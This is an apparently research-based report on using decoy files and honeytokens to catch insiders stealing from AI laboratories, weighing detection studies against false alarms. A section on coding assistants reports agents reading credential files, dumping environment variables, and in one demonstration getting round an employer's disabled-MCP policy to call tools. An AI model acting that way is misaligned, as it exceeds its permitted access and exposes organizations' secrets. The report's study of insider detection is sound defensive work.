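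The interviews explain some of the difficulty of catching insiders as they take data out. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) counts 24 techniques that participants used to get data out and 76 that they used to avoid detection or blame, such as blending the theft into normal activity, converting files and involving other people. Many of these broke no rule. Many of the ways of removing data showed up in the logs, but malicious use was hard to tell from legitimate use, and MITRE notes that other staff use some of the same techniques every day for honest work. It therefore advises putting more effort into the stage before the data leaves. That is probably sound, but xAI says it found Li's copying by reviewing logs from data loss prevention software, so such tools can still catch someone, even if late.

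MITRE later combined the 2021 data with a 2018 study in which 150 on-site employees did the same searching and collecting without sending anything out. The combined set contained 8,626 kinds of cyber activity. Malicious employees again used different strategies from honest ones, and most of the indicators held for both remote and on-site staff. Most of the indicators also required monitoring software on the employee's own computer, because they could not be detected from the network alone. MITRE advised against treating late working as a sign of risk unless it was extreme, which matters for laboratories where people start training runs at midnight.

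The same analyses tested whether the order of actions was revealing. From about 8,000 activities already identified as indicators, the team generated 5,957,005 sequences, and only 13 looked potentially useful. With nearly six million sequences and a few hundred participants, some of the 13 may have looked useful by chance. MITRE concluded that security teams should look for risky activities that occur together, whatever their order.

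The published summaries do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders' Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes the indicators as statistically significant, but a significant difference between group averages can still be a poor guide to any one person. MITRE gives the indicators free to people who run insider-risk programmes, which keeps them from potential thieves but makes independent checking harder. The participants were playing a part, with no new job at stake and no fear of prison, so real thieves might be more careful or more hurried.

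### The reply on behavioural signals

The obvious objection is the number of false alarms. The 2007 system flagged about 1.5 percent of users a day. At that rate, a laboratory of 2,000 people would get about 30 names a day, and if it employed one thief, at least 29 of those people would be honest. Some names would recur, and a team could set a higher threshold, though it would then miss more thefts. It would still have far more to investigate than in the earlier example, where ten people touched a decoy in a year.

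Decoy supporters can also cite the 2009 result. Someone who downloads every document on a topic will probably download any decoy among them, so a decoy could detect "grab and go" without software that records everything each person does. A decoy would miss a thief who takes only a few known files, but behavioural software might too, because the clearest difference in the experiment was in quantity.

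Monitoring each person's files, clipboard and browsing is also more intrusive than logging contact with a few decoys, so a sceptic who objects to decoys because they show distrust has little reason to prefer it. The argument for monitoring is that it covers the real files an informed thief would take.

### Support from the organization

Maloof and Stephens noted that malicious insiders are often disgruntled, so a better working environment might reduce the threat. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this idea into what they call positive deterrence. Moore (2017), in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, distinguishes negative incentives, which constrain staff or detect and punish misconduct, from positive ones, which encourage people to act in the organization's interest. He accepts that negative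 incentives are necessary but argues that relying on them too much can alienate staff and make the threat worse. Decoys are negative incentives in this sense, although Moore's paper does not study them.

Moore describes three ways to align a person's interests with their employer's. Job engagement is how absorbed people are in their work, and connectedness is how much they trust and feel close to colleagues. Perceived organizational support is how much they believe the organization values their contribution, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. An employer can improve perceived support with flexible hours, pay in line with the industry and supervisors who attend to staff needs.

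The institute's direct evidence is thin. Its researchers studied three prominent insider incidents and found that perceived support was extremely poor, while engagement and connectedness were low. They then surveyed members of a group that sets up insider-threat programmes and received 23 responses. Organizations with more perceived support reported less intentional misconduct (slope −1.04, significant at the 95 percent level). Moore calls the analysis exploratory and says it does not allow him to generalize.

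Causation could also run the other way, since an organization that has suffered misconduct may tighten its rules and then seem less supportive. The measure of misconduct covered counterproductive behaviour in general, of which theft of secrets is a small part. Broader research on work, including several studies that Moore cites, links poor support to such behaviour, but findings about rudeness or idleness are of little use in predicting who will copy a laboratory's code.

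Moore also simulated a workforce of about 1,000. Employees move between being satisfied and dissatisfied with the organization, some of the dissatisfied become disgruntled, and a few of the disgruntled attack. The simulation starts with 55 percent satisfied, based on a survey of US federal employees, and 18 percent disgruntled, based on a Gallup estimate of workers who are "actively disengaged". Each year 0.2 percent of the disgruntled begin an attack, so 180 disgruntled employees would begin 0.36 attacks a year, or about one every three years. If better support halved the disgruntled group, there would be about one attack every five and a half years.

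That improvement follows from the model's assumption that only disgruntled people become attackers. Moore calls the model's assumptions "simple (but arguable)" and chose several of the monthly rates to make the totals match the surveys. The simulation shows how large the benefit would be if the theory were right, but it is not evidence for the theory.

### Recruited agents

Support would do little against someone who never had a grievance. RAND describes intelligence services that train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and cites Marcus Klingberg, a senior scientist at Israel's biological research institute who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Others act for money, as O'Brien said he did at Rippling, or under threat to themselves or their families. A researcher with a better offer from a competitor may like their employer and still want to take a copy of their work.

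Sceptics can answer that recruitment often starts with a grievance. RAND explains that recruiters can hide their identity and choose a story to suit the target, so an employee who thinks the company is too secretive will hear from someone who appears to want transparency. People who feel able to raise that complaint at work may be less open to the approach. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of removing information. Hindsight may have shaped some of those memories, but such warnings reach a security team only if staff trust it enough to report a friend.

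Decoys have no special advantage against a planted agent, who after several years in the job knows the files as well as any colleague.

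## Whether insiders who know the environment are caught

Several research groups have tested decoys or similar methods on volunteers playing thieves. The most impressive results come from volunteers who had never seen the files. Few tests have involved people who knew the systems, and decoys played little or no part in those tests.

### Forty students at a stranger's computer

*On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, by Ben Salem and Stolfo, describes an experiment at Columbia University, where Bowen and colleagues built their decoy-document service. Forty computer science students played masqueraders. Each read a story in which they were short of money and on bad terms with a coworker, who had gone to lunch and left a computer logged in. They had 15 minutes to search it for anything that could bring them money. The researchers had placed 30 decoys on the computer.

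Seventeen of the 40 students touched a decoy in the first minute, ten more did in the second, and all 40 had within ten minutes. Ben Salem and Stolfo also ran two control scenarios. In one, participants needed the coworker's computer to finish an urgent project because their own hard drive had failed. In the other, they had no particular reason to use it. These participants touched very few decoys, which suggests that the thieves touched them because of their motive and not just because they were using an unfamiliar machine. Ben Salem and Stolfo give the details in a separate paper on decoy placement.

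The participants were unfamiliar with the files by design. Researchers usually prefer to put the same person through every scenario, because differences between people then cancel out. Ben Salem and Stolfo rejected that method because they had assumed an attacker who did not know the file system, and participants would know it by their second scenario. They instead recruited everyone from one department so that participants would have similar skills. The experiment therefore did not test how decoys perform against someone who knows the files.

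Suppose that one in ten of the files that look promising to a thief is a decoy, and that the thief cannot tell which. The chance of opening n files without touching a decoy is then 0.9ⁿ, so a stranger who opens 20 files avoids every decoy about 12 percent of the time. An engineer who already knows which three files to take opens only those, and the chance that one of them is a decoy is close to zero. Detection depends heavily on how many files a thief must open to find the right one, and the Columbia story increased that number.

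Ben Salem and Stolfo also report that combining decoys with software that learned how each user normally searched detected masqueraders more accurately than the software alone. That is a good reason to use both on a laptop that a stranger might pick up, though neither does much to detect a colleague who has no need to search.

### MITRE's simulated insiders

*Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders*, by Maybury, Chase and colleagues including Spitzner, reports a trial in which the people playing thieves were closer to real staff. The trial ran in the winter of 2003–04, during a six-month workshop that a US intelligence research body sponsored at MITRE. Three people acted as malicious insiders on a live MITRE network with 75 active users, while sensors collected more than 11 million records over three months from sources including badge readers and mail servers.

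The team gave each insider a name and a job. Pal was an analyst who looked up material he had no need to know, a type modeled partly on Ana Montes, who spied from inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Jill administered a news server. Jack was a system administrator who set out to disrupt or damage the network.

Maybury and colleagues describe a decoy web page, meant for Pal, that listed invented operatives in the region that interested him. A program that combined evidence from many sensors treated a visit to the page as one sign of malice, along with others such as searches on a country outside a person's remit, badge use after hours and encrypted email. The paper gives results for each detection method but none for the decoy by itself, so the trial does not show whether the decoy made any difference.

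Overall the methods detected two of the three insiders within a week of their first suspicious act and the third within two weeks. Performance varied a lot between methods:

- StealthWatch, a commercial tool that looks for unusual network traffic, helped an analyst identify Jack within a day. It missed Pal and Jill, who did no scanning or heavy downloading.
- A method that compared activity with models of how insiders behave flagged all three. However, it put Jill on its watch list on 24 January, 18 days before she did anything wrong, so that listing can't have been a response to her misconduct.
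- The program that combined the evidence, including the decoy, found two of the three with little tuning. Its reported error rates were a third to two thirds of insiders missed, and either none or 3 percent of users wrongly flagged.

Three actors are too few for any of these rates to mean much. The trial also favoured the detection of Pal, because the organizers disclosed only his behaviour, not that of the other two actors, to the people building the sensors. The decoy page fitted his interests, so in that way it was more like the bait that Rippling sent to Deel than a standing decoy, whose designer has to guess what an unknown thief will want.

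Jack's case matters more for a research laboratory. Maybury and colleagues expected a future insider with an administrator's skills to be stealthier, partly because such a person might not have to explore the network before acting. A decoy has little chance of catching a thief who doesn't explore. In the trial, Jack gave himself away through obvious activity such as scanning, though Maybury and colleagues say other sensors would have detected him without it. A patient administrator who only wanted to copy files would probably have produced fewer signs.

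### Active indicators

A thief who knows about a decoy can avoid it. Security researchers have therefore tried sending a stimulus to everyone on staff and watching how they react, a method called active indicators. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for this work from March 2016 to December 2019 under the Scientific advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) programme.

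Using a stimulus appealed partly because insiders are hard to identify by type. When IARPA invited proposals in 2015, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the convicted spy Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden seem to have had few traits in common (FAS, 2015). Both had apparently passed their polygraph tests. Using a stimulus requires an assumption only about how a person with something to hide will react, not about their character.

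*SCITE*, IARPA's summary of the programme, gives the example of a message suggesting that the organization may notice certain kinds of file search. Someone searching for ordinary work will probably ignore it, while a spy may stop. Knowing the file store does not help a thief avoid a message that goes to everyone. But an experienced employee knows how such notices normally look and what the organization really checks, which may help a thief suspect a test and carry on as before.

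The most realistic SCITE study used an alternate-reality game, in which participants live through an invented situation using everyday tools such as email. In *Using alternate reality games to find a needle in a haystack*, Wasko, Rhodes and colleagues (2021) had each participant play an honest employee and an insider in turn. In both roles, participants received emails containing active indicators. Some emails offered an opportunity to gather information, some were meant to make an insider take steps to avoid accidental discovery, and others were meant to draw out unusual alertness to security.

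The emails offering information worked best. For most of them, participants playing insiders were significantly more likely to take the bait, for example by applying for an administrative position that would give them more access. Differences in personality cannot explain the result because the same people played both roles. Wasko and colleagues also gave participants a lot of freedom in how to respond, so the difference held despite a fair amount of the variation found in ordinary office behavior.

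This is the best experimental support for the principle behind decoys, that people with bad intentions respond more strongly to an offer of information. It is weaker support for decoys in an open laboratory, where researchers normally ask for more access when they start a project. An honest researcher there resembles the game's insider more closely than an office clerk would. The offer is also least tempting to someone who already has the access. Li, the xAI engineer who the company said had access across its entire technology stack, would have gained little from an administrative post.

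IARPA reports that a trusted agent of the US government and a commercial organization deployed active indicators, but gives no results. The main public evidence is therefore the game and several laboratory studies.

Some of those studies tracked eye movements, including eight by a team at the University of Central Florida that *Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* (2019) summarizes. Volunteers played US agents planted in a Swiss bank or a Russian intelligence unit, while control participants did matching work legitimately. The team told them that it was monitoring their eyes and that suspected insiders would face severe penalties. In one scenario, the team flagged 46 percent of the insiders and 9 percent of the controls by measuring how long they fixed their gaze after a warning sign. It concluded that attempts to hide interest in a honeytoken are more useful for detection than the interest itself.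 The method would be hard for a laboratory to use because it needs a camera at each desk and work that follows a fixed pattern on the screen.

### What role-play can show about a real thief

The Columbia, MITRE and SCITE experiments described so far all relied on people who were pretending. Ben Salem and Stolfo defend this by citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed an authority even against their own values. They argue that an innocent student will act the part of a masquerader if the scenario is clear. That may be true, but it also means that much of the student's behavior is obedience. The Columbia students followed a scenario that gave them 15 minutes to search a coworker's computer for anything valuable. A thief on the staff decides what to take and can spread the work over months, as Ding did.

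Role-play is better suited to comparisons. When two groups do the same task and only the motive differs, the motive is the likely cause of any difference in behaviour. The control scenarios at Columbia and the paired roles in the alternate-reality game are valuable for this reason. Role-play can also confirm that an alert works when someone touches a decoy. It cannot measure how often a real thief on the staff would touch one, because the actor risks nothing. The Central Florida team found fewer signs of stress in its insiders than it had expected, and suggested that a laboratory may not be able to reproduce what a real insider feels.

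One SCITE project came closer to real disloyalty by letting participants choose whether to betray their team. In *Detecting Betrayers in Online Environments Using Active Indicators*, Rizzo, Jemmali and colleagues (2018) recruited 348 people online for a guessing game between teams. After the first round, some players received a secret offer of $2 to pass information to the other team. Of the players analysed, 76 accepted, 74 declined and 83 received no offer. The researchers then presented 13 active indicators, such as a chance to give a low opinion of the team, to see whether the betrayers reacted differently.

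The best single measure, the number of chat messages a player typed, identified 30 percent of the betrayers. That was about six times the rate for other players, which implies that it also flagged about 5 percent of them. Rizzo and colleagues had expected betrayers to withdraw from the team, but betrayers talked more, sending about 23 messages on average after the offer, compared with 17 from players who declined and 13 from those who never had the choice. The researchers suspect that the betrayers were trying to look like good team members. Because the betrayers did the opposite of what the researchers expected, a security team should be cautious about designing decoys around its own guess at how a thief thinks.

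Players' teammates in the project were scripted programs, and the researchers excluded 115 of the 348 players because they said they suspected this or did not complete a survey. That was reasonable for a study of guilt towards teammates. But decoys have to deceive insiders who notice when something in the environment is false, so a test of decoys that dropped such people would overstate how well they work.

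*Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database* describes another approach, in which a separate team inserted simulated malicious activity into records of what a company's employees did on their computers. The background activity is real, which makes this a good test for software that looks for unusual behaviour. But it would be a poor test of decoys, because the people who write the simulated theft also decide whether the thief touches one.

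Volunteers who are given a job that involves the data still lack an insider's knowledge of it. *WiP* (2024) summarizes a honeytoken experiment at Ben-Gurion University in which students played bankers handling loan requests, some of them fake. The students did not have a banker's years of experience with real customers to compare the requests with.

### The missing test

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of decoys on the staff of an AI developer. Recent work on decoys for AI systems focuses on outsiders. *InferD* (2026), for example, presents a honeypot that imitates the servers on which organizations run AI models. The honeypot does not run a model, partly because an attacker could manipulate a real one. It is designed for studying people who come across exposed servers, not engineers who work on a laboratory's own servers.

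The gap also exists outside AI. Homoliak and colleagues list decoys that researchers have proposed against insiders, including false emails, fake database entries and invented social network profiles. But *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) notes that the effectiveness of such measures against insiders "is not measured yet", since insiders probably know that these tools are in use.

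In MITRE's 2021 experiment, employees worked on their own employer's live network and were told not to get caught. MITRE's published summaries mention no decoys. Someone could repeat the experiment with decoys and assign some participants to steal from their own project and others from a project they had never worked on. The difference between the two detection rates would measure how much familiarity helps a thief avoid detection. The participants would still be acting, but those stealing from their own project would know the files, unlike the Columbia students.

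### A decoy checkpoint in a shared model store

Until someone runs such a test, we can only reason from an example. Suppose a laboratory keeps its checkpoints in a shared store that 300 people can read. The security team adds a fake checkpoint that looks like a strong, unreleased version of a real project, and sets an alert for anyone who copies it. Whether the decoy catches an insider depends on how well that person knows the laboratory's projects.

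The person who ran the project knows its history better than the security team. If they are honest, they will probably ask colleagues where the extra checkpoint came from, and soon the whole project team will be discussing it. If they want to steal the model, they already know where the real one is. To convince this person, the security team would need help from someone who knows the project equally well, and that helper would then know about the decoy. A decoy based on an invented project would not contradict anyone's memory, but a thief who wants a particular model would have no reason to take it.

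A colleague on another team, by contrast, may have heard that the project went well but has never followed its progress, so an unfamiliar checkpoint does not stand out. If this colleague is collecting models to take to a competitor, there is a fair chance they will take the decoy too. The Columbia result is most relevant here, although even this colleague knows more about the store than the students knew about the computer in front of them. A colleague who works on similar models or regularly borrows from the project will know more still.

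The engineer who maintains the storage may know nothing about the model's quality, but they deal with every folder in the store and may have to move it, back it up or delete it. If the security team doesn't tell this engineer about the decoy, ordinary maintenance may set off the alert or destroy the decoy. If the team does tell them, one of the people with the widest access knows what to avoid. The engineer may also run the systems that record access.

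The security team can reduce this last problem but not remove it. It could tell one storage engineer and monitor that person by other means, or keep the decoys on storage that it manages itself. It could also replace the decoys often, so that knowledge of them goes out of date. All of these options take staff time, and someone must still know where the current decoys are. The team could also adapt RAND's rule that two people approve any change to sensitive code, so that no one person can alter both a decoy and its alert.

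In all these cases, a decoy works only when the security team knows more about the files than the person looking at them. People usually get broad access because their work requires it, and that work also teaches them which files belong there. A new executive may have access to everything without knowing the files, but in a research laboratory the people with the most access will usually be the hardest to deceive.

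A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that ten of the 300 readers worked on the project and five maintain the storage, and that the decoy catches none of the thieves among these 15 people and 40 percent of those among the other 285. It then catches 38 percent of all thieves if everyone is equally likely to steal, but only 20 percent if half of all thieves are among the 15. The second assumption is plausible, since the files in both the Li and Ding cases concerned systems close to the engineers' own work.

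## How often honest staff set off decoys

A researcher who copies another team's fake checkpoint could be a thief, but is more likely to want a baseline to compare with their own model. Decoys work on people who don't know the files well, and most of those people are honest. Papers on decoys often assume that honest staff don't set them off. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating realistic honeytokens, calls any interaction with a decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". That is true only if honest people, and programs acting for them, never touch one.

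### Curiosity, routine work and software

Some honest people open a decoy on purpose because its name interests them. They have no work-related reason to open it, but in an open laboratory they may not be breaking any rule.

Some honest staff touch a decoy during routine work. An engineer who moves a directory to cheaper storage copies everything in it, and one who clears out old files may open a few to see what they are. A keyword search can also lead someone to a decoy that looks like the document they need.

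In the remaining cases, a program touches the decoy and its user may never know. Backup tools and search indexers do this, and now AI coding assistants do too. In *PhantomFS*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2020) considered placing decoys among a computer's system files because an attacker can hardly avoid those, but warned that ordinary indexing and search services might then cause excessive false alarms.

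Different kinds of innocent access to a decoy may look the same in the log, but a fix that prevents one kind may not prevent another. For example, a clear label can warn off a curious reader but won't stop a backup program.

### The Columbia placement study

The best measurements come from the Columbia University group that built the Decoy Document Distributor. The group first published them in 2011, and *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) gives the full account. Fifty-two computer science students planted decoys on their own computers. Each student planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys, with 13 students at each number. They chose the locations and names themselves, and were advised to pick names that they would recognize as fake but that a thief would find tempting. One student, who had never known anyone called Sylvia, named a decoy TaxReturnSylvia.pdf.

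Monitoring software ran for about seven days on average and recorded each time a person or program read, copied or compressed a decoy. Ben Salem ignored alerts from the first hour, when students were still arranging the files.

Ben Salem then compared these honest touches with those of the 40 students who played masqueraders at a coworker's computer. They worked in groups of ten, with a different number of decoys for each group. (The comparison with innocent scenarios used 30.)

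| Decoys on the computer | Touches by 13 honest owners in about a week | Touches per owner | Alerts caused by 10 masqueraders | Average time to detect a masquerader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.15 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 0.46 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 0.69 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 1.85 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

Four times as many decoys led to twelve times as many touches by honest users. One student made nine of the 24 touches in the largest group, which exaggerates the increase. But more than half of that group touched at least one decoy, so the result doesn't depend on that student alone. The groups were small, and Ben Salem called for a longer study.

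Ten decoys were enough to catch every masquerader in the group, so adding more did little for detection. Ben Salem recommended 20 as the best compromise, but a team worried about false alarms could reasonably choose ten. With ten, honest users touched decoys a third as often, and detecting a masquerader took about two and a half minutes longer.

The location of decoys mattered at least as much as their number. Twenty-eight masqueraders touched the decoy in one location where no honest owner had. Decoys in four other locations caused several false alarms and caught nobody. The Downloads folder had the most false alarms, with nine, eight of them from one student. The My Music folder had the second most. The students knew which files were decoys, but their media players probably opened them while looking for new songs.

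A decoy's visibility also mattered more than its subject. The three decoys that masqueraders were most likely to open were in desktop folders named Important, Notes and Insurance. One contained medical test results. Although the masqueraders were mainly after financial information, they opened this file more often than financial decoys that were harder to find. About 88 percent of their decoy touches came from browsing folders by hand and 12 percent from a desktop search tool. That split probably doesn't apply to a large research store, where people often search by keyword. A decoy's wording would matter more there because it determines which searches find it.

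Ben Salem called the overall rate of less than one false alarm per user per week "very encouraging". That is reasonable for someone checking alerts on their own laptop, but a security team that put ten decoys on each of 2,000 laptops would get about 300 alerts a week even at the lowest rate in the table.

Unlike laboratory staff, the students had also planted the decoys themselves, so they could not mistake one for a real document. Nearly all their touches must therefore have been slips or the work of software. Colleagues who have not been told about a decoy in a shared store can make the same slips and can also believe the file is real. A shared decoy may have hundreds of honest visitors, whereas each decoy in the study had one. But a laboratory would need far fewer decoys per person, which would tend to reduce touches by honest staff, so the study can't provide a rate for laboratories.

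### The 2019 follow-up

Columbia researchers and colleagues later ran a larger study with 160 people, described in *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (Voris, Song and colleagues, 2019). They reported that decoys did not interfere with normal activity. They also reported that their system, which combined decoys with a profile of each user's behaviour, would detect an intruder within 15 minutes with 95 percent accuracy and raise at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use.

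Slides by Stolfo, Voris and Ben Salem (2014), in *Active Authentication*, apparently about the same study, show where these figures come from. The 160 people used their computers normally for about a week, and 22 others played masqueraders for 15 minutes each. The researchers decided in advance to allow at most one false alarm per 40-hour week. The system checked the user every three minutes, or 800 times in 40 hours, so at most one check in 800 could raise a false alarm. At that setting, a single check recognized a masquerader about 51 percent of the time. If five checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss is 0.49⁵, or about 3 percent, which is the basis for the claim of detection within 15 minutes.

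Assuming independence is generous, because a masquerader who behaves enough like the owner to pass the first check will probably pass the second. More importantly, the false alarms come from the combined system, so the limit does not show how often honest people touched decoys. The study therefore adds little to the 2011 figures on that point, despite having three times as many honest participants. Stolfo also had a commercial interest, since his company, Allure Security Technology, held an exclusive licence to Columbia's patents on the method.

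### Evidence on curiosity

The Columbia students had planted the fakes themselves, so they had no reason to be curious about them. Evidence on curiosity has to come from other settings, such as hospitals. Spitzner's decoy record for an invented patient, John F. Kennedy, depends on staff being unable to resist a famous name. In 2007 Palisades Medical Center in New Jersey suspended 27 employees who, despite a strict duty of privacy, had looked at the records of the actor George Clooney, whom it had treated after a motorcycle accident.

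That case became news because of the patient, so it isn't evidence of how often hospital staff look at ordinary records. It does suggest that one item, if interesting enough, can attract dozens of people in a single workplace, very few of whom are likely to be thieves. A decoy record that catches them is still useful to a hospital, because looking is itself the offence. In a laboratory that lets staff read other teams' files, a decoy announcing an unreleased model might attract just as many people, none of whom broke a rule by looking. The security team would have to explain to each of them why it was questioning them.

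People sometimes open things that aren't theirs for reasons other than curiosity. In 2016 Matthew Tischer and colleagues reported leaving 297 USB drives around a large American university campus. People picked up 98 percent of them and opened files on at least 45 percent. Most of those who explained why said they wanted to find the owner. The drive's appearance did not make people more likely to open it.

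The 45 percent figure doesn't carry over to a file store, because a drive on the ground is conspicuous, while a decoy may sit among millions of files and most staff will never see it. The motive carries over better. A responsible researcher who comes across a large checkpoint with no named owner may open it to find out whose it is, and so set off the alert, especially if the storage team has been asking people to free up space.

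### Coding assistants and other software

Ben Salem had to prevent false alarms from software even in a controlled experiment. A desktop search tool would have set off an alert when it scanned a decoy, so Ben Salem had the tool index every decoy before the masqueraders started. A laboratory can also index each decoy when it plants it, but rebuilding the index later could still cause alerts.

Coding assistants are harder to allow for because nobody knows in advance which files they will open. An assistant usually runs with the engineer's own permissions. In the personal blog post *Honeypots for AI Agents*, obormot points out that a well-behaved assistant may collect credential files while gathering background for a task, even if nobody intended it to.

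TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case of this kind that the security company NordLayer observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also contained production passwords and logins for other systems. The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are program settings that often include passwords. These secrets were real, but if the file had also contained a decoy password that triggered an alert when read, the security team could have received ten alerts about an engineer who had only asked for a code review.

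GitGuardian, a company that sells honeytokens, planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026). The company then gave the repository to an AI agent built for penetration testing, which looks for weaknesses by trying to break in. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

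In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. It also recovered, from the repository's history, a key that someone had deleted straight after adding it. The model declined to use what it found. In this test, a decoy that raised an alert when read would have gone off in almost every run, while one that raised an alert when used would never have gone off. An agent built for penetration testing probably looks harder for secrets than an ordinary coding assistant, but honest engineers do ask for security reviews.

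Some assistants go further and use the decoy. In 2026 Thinkst, which makes decoys, released one aimed at software that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. The decoy is an entry in a configuration file that points to a server offering false tools, some of which appear to hand out credentials. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the employer's policy had turned MCP off. The assistant still read the file, wrote its own commands to contact the server and listed the tools. When the user asked it to call one, it did so and set off the alert.

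An AI assistant may connect to a decoy MCP server without its user knowing how it got there. Thinkst presents this as an advantage, because it reveals assistants that get around restrictions, but a team looking for human thieves would have to treat it as a source of false alarms. Thinkst suggests alerting on any connection if staff do not use MCP, and only on tool calls if they already do.

Security alerts also suggest how often coding assistants handle credentials, though this evidence does not involve decoys. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined alerts that coding assistants had set off on customers' Windows computers in one week of June 2026. Attempts to reach stored credentials made up 56.2 percent of the activity the security software blocked, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026). One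 assistant listed the credentials in Windows's own password store, where it would have seen any decoy stored there. The percentage is a share of blocked activity, so it does not show how many developers would cause an alert in a given week.

A survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms by 1Password, which sells password management, found that about four in ten organizations had AI agents that reached data without approval. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes one respondent's account of an agent that took data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. Such an agent could also come across a decoy, but no published count shows how often honest staff's AI assistants set one off. The rate is probably rising as staff hand more of their searching to assistants, and a laboratory's measurements from before its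 staff adopted them are a poor guide to the current rate.

### Why tempting decoys catch honest staff

Since an enticing decoy also draws honest colleagues, making it more tempting is worthwhile only if thieves respond more strongly than they do.

In the Columbia experiments, which put 30 decoys on a computer, students playing thieves averaged nine touches each, while those in the two innocent scenarios averaged 0.05 and zero. However, the decoys imitated tax forms, receipts and medical records, which were no use to a student who had borrowed the computer to finish a project. In a research laboratory, a decoy that imitates valuable research also imitates what honest staff need for their jobs. False logins and payroll records should distinguish thieves from honest staff better, because they would interest some thieves but are useless for research. They would not tempt a thief who wants only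 a training method.

### Remedies and their cost in detection

Ben Salem advises keeping decoys out of busy folders and folders that programs scan automatically. A laboratory could also leave decoys out of its search results. At Columbia, this would have removed only about an eighth of the masqueraders' touches, since most came from browsing. The share lost would be larger in a data store too big to browse, where a thief relies on search as much as anyone else. Leaving decoys out of search would do little to stop false alarms from coding assistants that look through folders and old versions of code directly.

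In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Voris, Boggs and Stolfo of Columbia proposed writing decoys in a language that the organization does not use. A text would be translated automatically, but tempting names, such as those of companies, would stay in English. Honest staff would see at once that the document was not part of their work. A thief attracted by the names might send it to a translation service, which would be a clearer sign of bad intent than opening it.

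The researchers tested only how well translation disguised a decoy. They took two paragraphs from each of five web articles, passed them through up to five languages and translated them back into English. The longest passage still matching the original averaged 12 percent of its length after one translation and about 7 percent after two. One article stayed among the top five Google results for its first sentence after every round of translation. A Hebrew professor rated the translated texts 5 out of 10 for intelligibility after one or two translations and 4 after three. No honest users took part, so the main benefit for them remains untested.

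Foreign-language decoys suit a small office better than an international laboratory, where someone may well read the language. Automatic translation is now so convenient that a curious colleague can use it as easily as a thief can. A malicious insider on the same team could also read the language, just as they could read any label.

The Columbia monitoring software could ignore a list of approved programs, which is a simple way to prevent false alarms from backups and indexers. However, a thief can then use an approved program to read the decoy. This is a minor problem with a backup tool that only administrators control, but a serious one with a coding assistant, because an engineer could ask it to read and summarize the files without triggering an alert. Recording which program opened the decoy, instead of ignoring it, keeps the evidence, but an analyst then has to work out whether the access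 was innocent.

**Alerts on use.** A team can set alerts to fire only when someone tries a false credential, not when someone reads it. According to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), GitGuardian claims a near-zero rate of false alarms for this approach because normal engineering gives nobody a reason to use a false credential. The claim is plausible, but honest staff could still set off an alert. The blog post on AI agents notes that a developer on a shared machine may find a planted credential and use it for a real task. Some scanning tools also test each credential they find, so a security engineer checking for leaked keys could trigger the alert.

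This remedy probably filters out more touches by honest staff than the other remedies do, but it also misses more thieves. In Columbia's earlier test with strangers, only a quarter of the visitors set off an alert this way. A researcher who steals code has even less reason to try one, since their own account already gives them access.

**Waiting for several touches.** In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues suggest acting only after the number of decoy accesses passes a threshold. This would filter out many isolated accidental touches, though not the student who touched decoys nine times in a week. It would also have missed one of the Columbia masqueraders, who suspected that the user's own files held nothing valuable, looked in the administrator's instead and touched a single decoy. An informed insider, who opens few files, is even less likely to reach a threshold.

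A security team could reduce false alarms by requiring a second kind of evidence. When Ben Salem combined decoy alerts with software that recognized abnormal searching, the false-positive rate fell by about a third, from 1.12 to 0.77 percent. To use this method, a laboratory would have to accept more monitoring of its staff.

Replacing decoys regularly limits what a storage engineer can learn about them, but Voris and Jermyn's group warns that false alarms may rise for a while after each replacement, until users become familiar with the new decoys. The owner of a personal computer soon learns which files are new, but nobody tells staff using a shared store with hidden decoys what has changed, so they may never become familiar with the new ones.

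## What an alert proves

An alert shows only that an account touched a decoy. Even after doing what it can to prevent honest touches, a security team still needs to know how likely it is that the account's owner is a thief. This probability, called the predictive value, depends on the share of account owners who are thieves (the base rate), the share of thieves who set off an alert, and the share of honest people who do.

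### Bayes' rule

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain how these numbers combine. In its example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is right 99 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among 10,000 people, the one sick person almost certainly tests positive, but so do about 100 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

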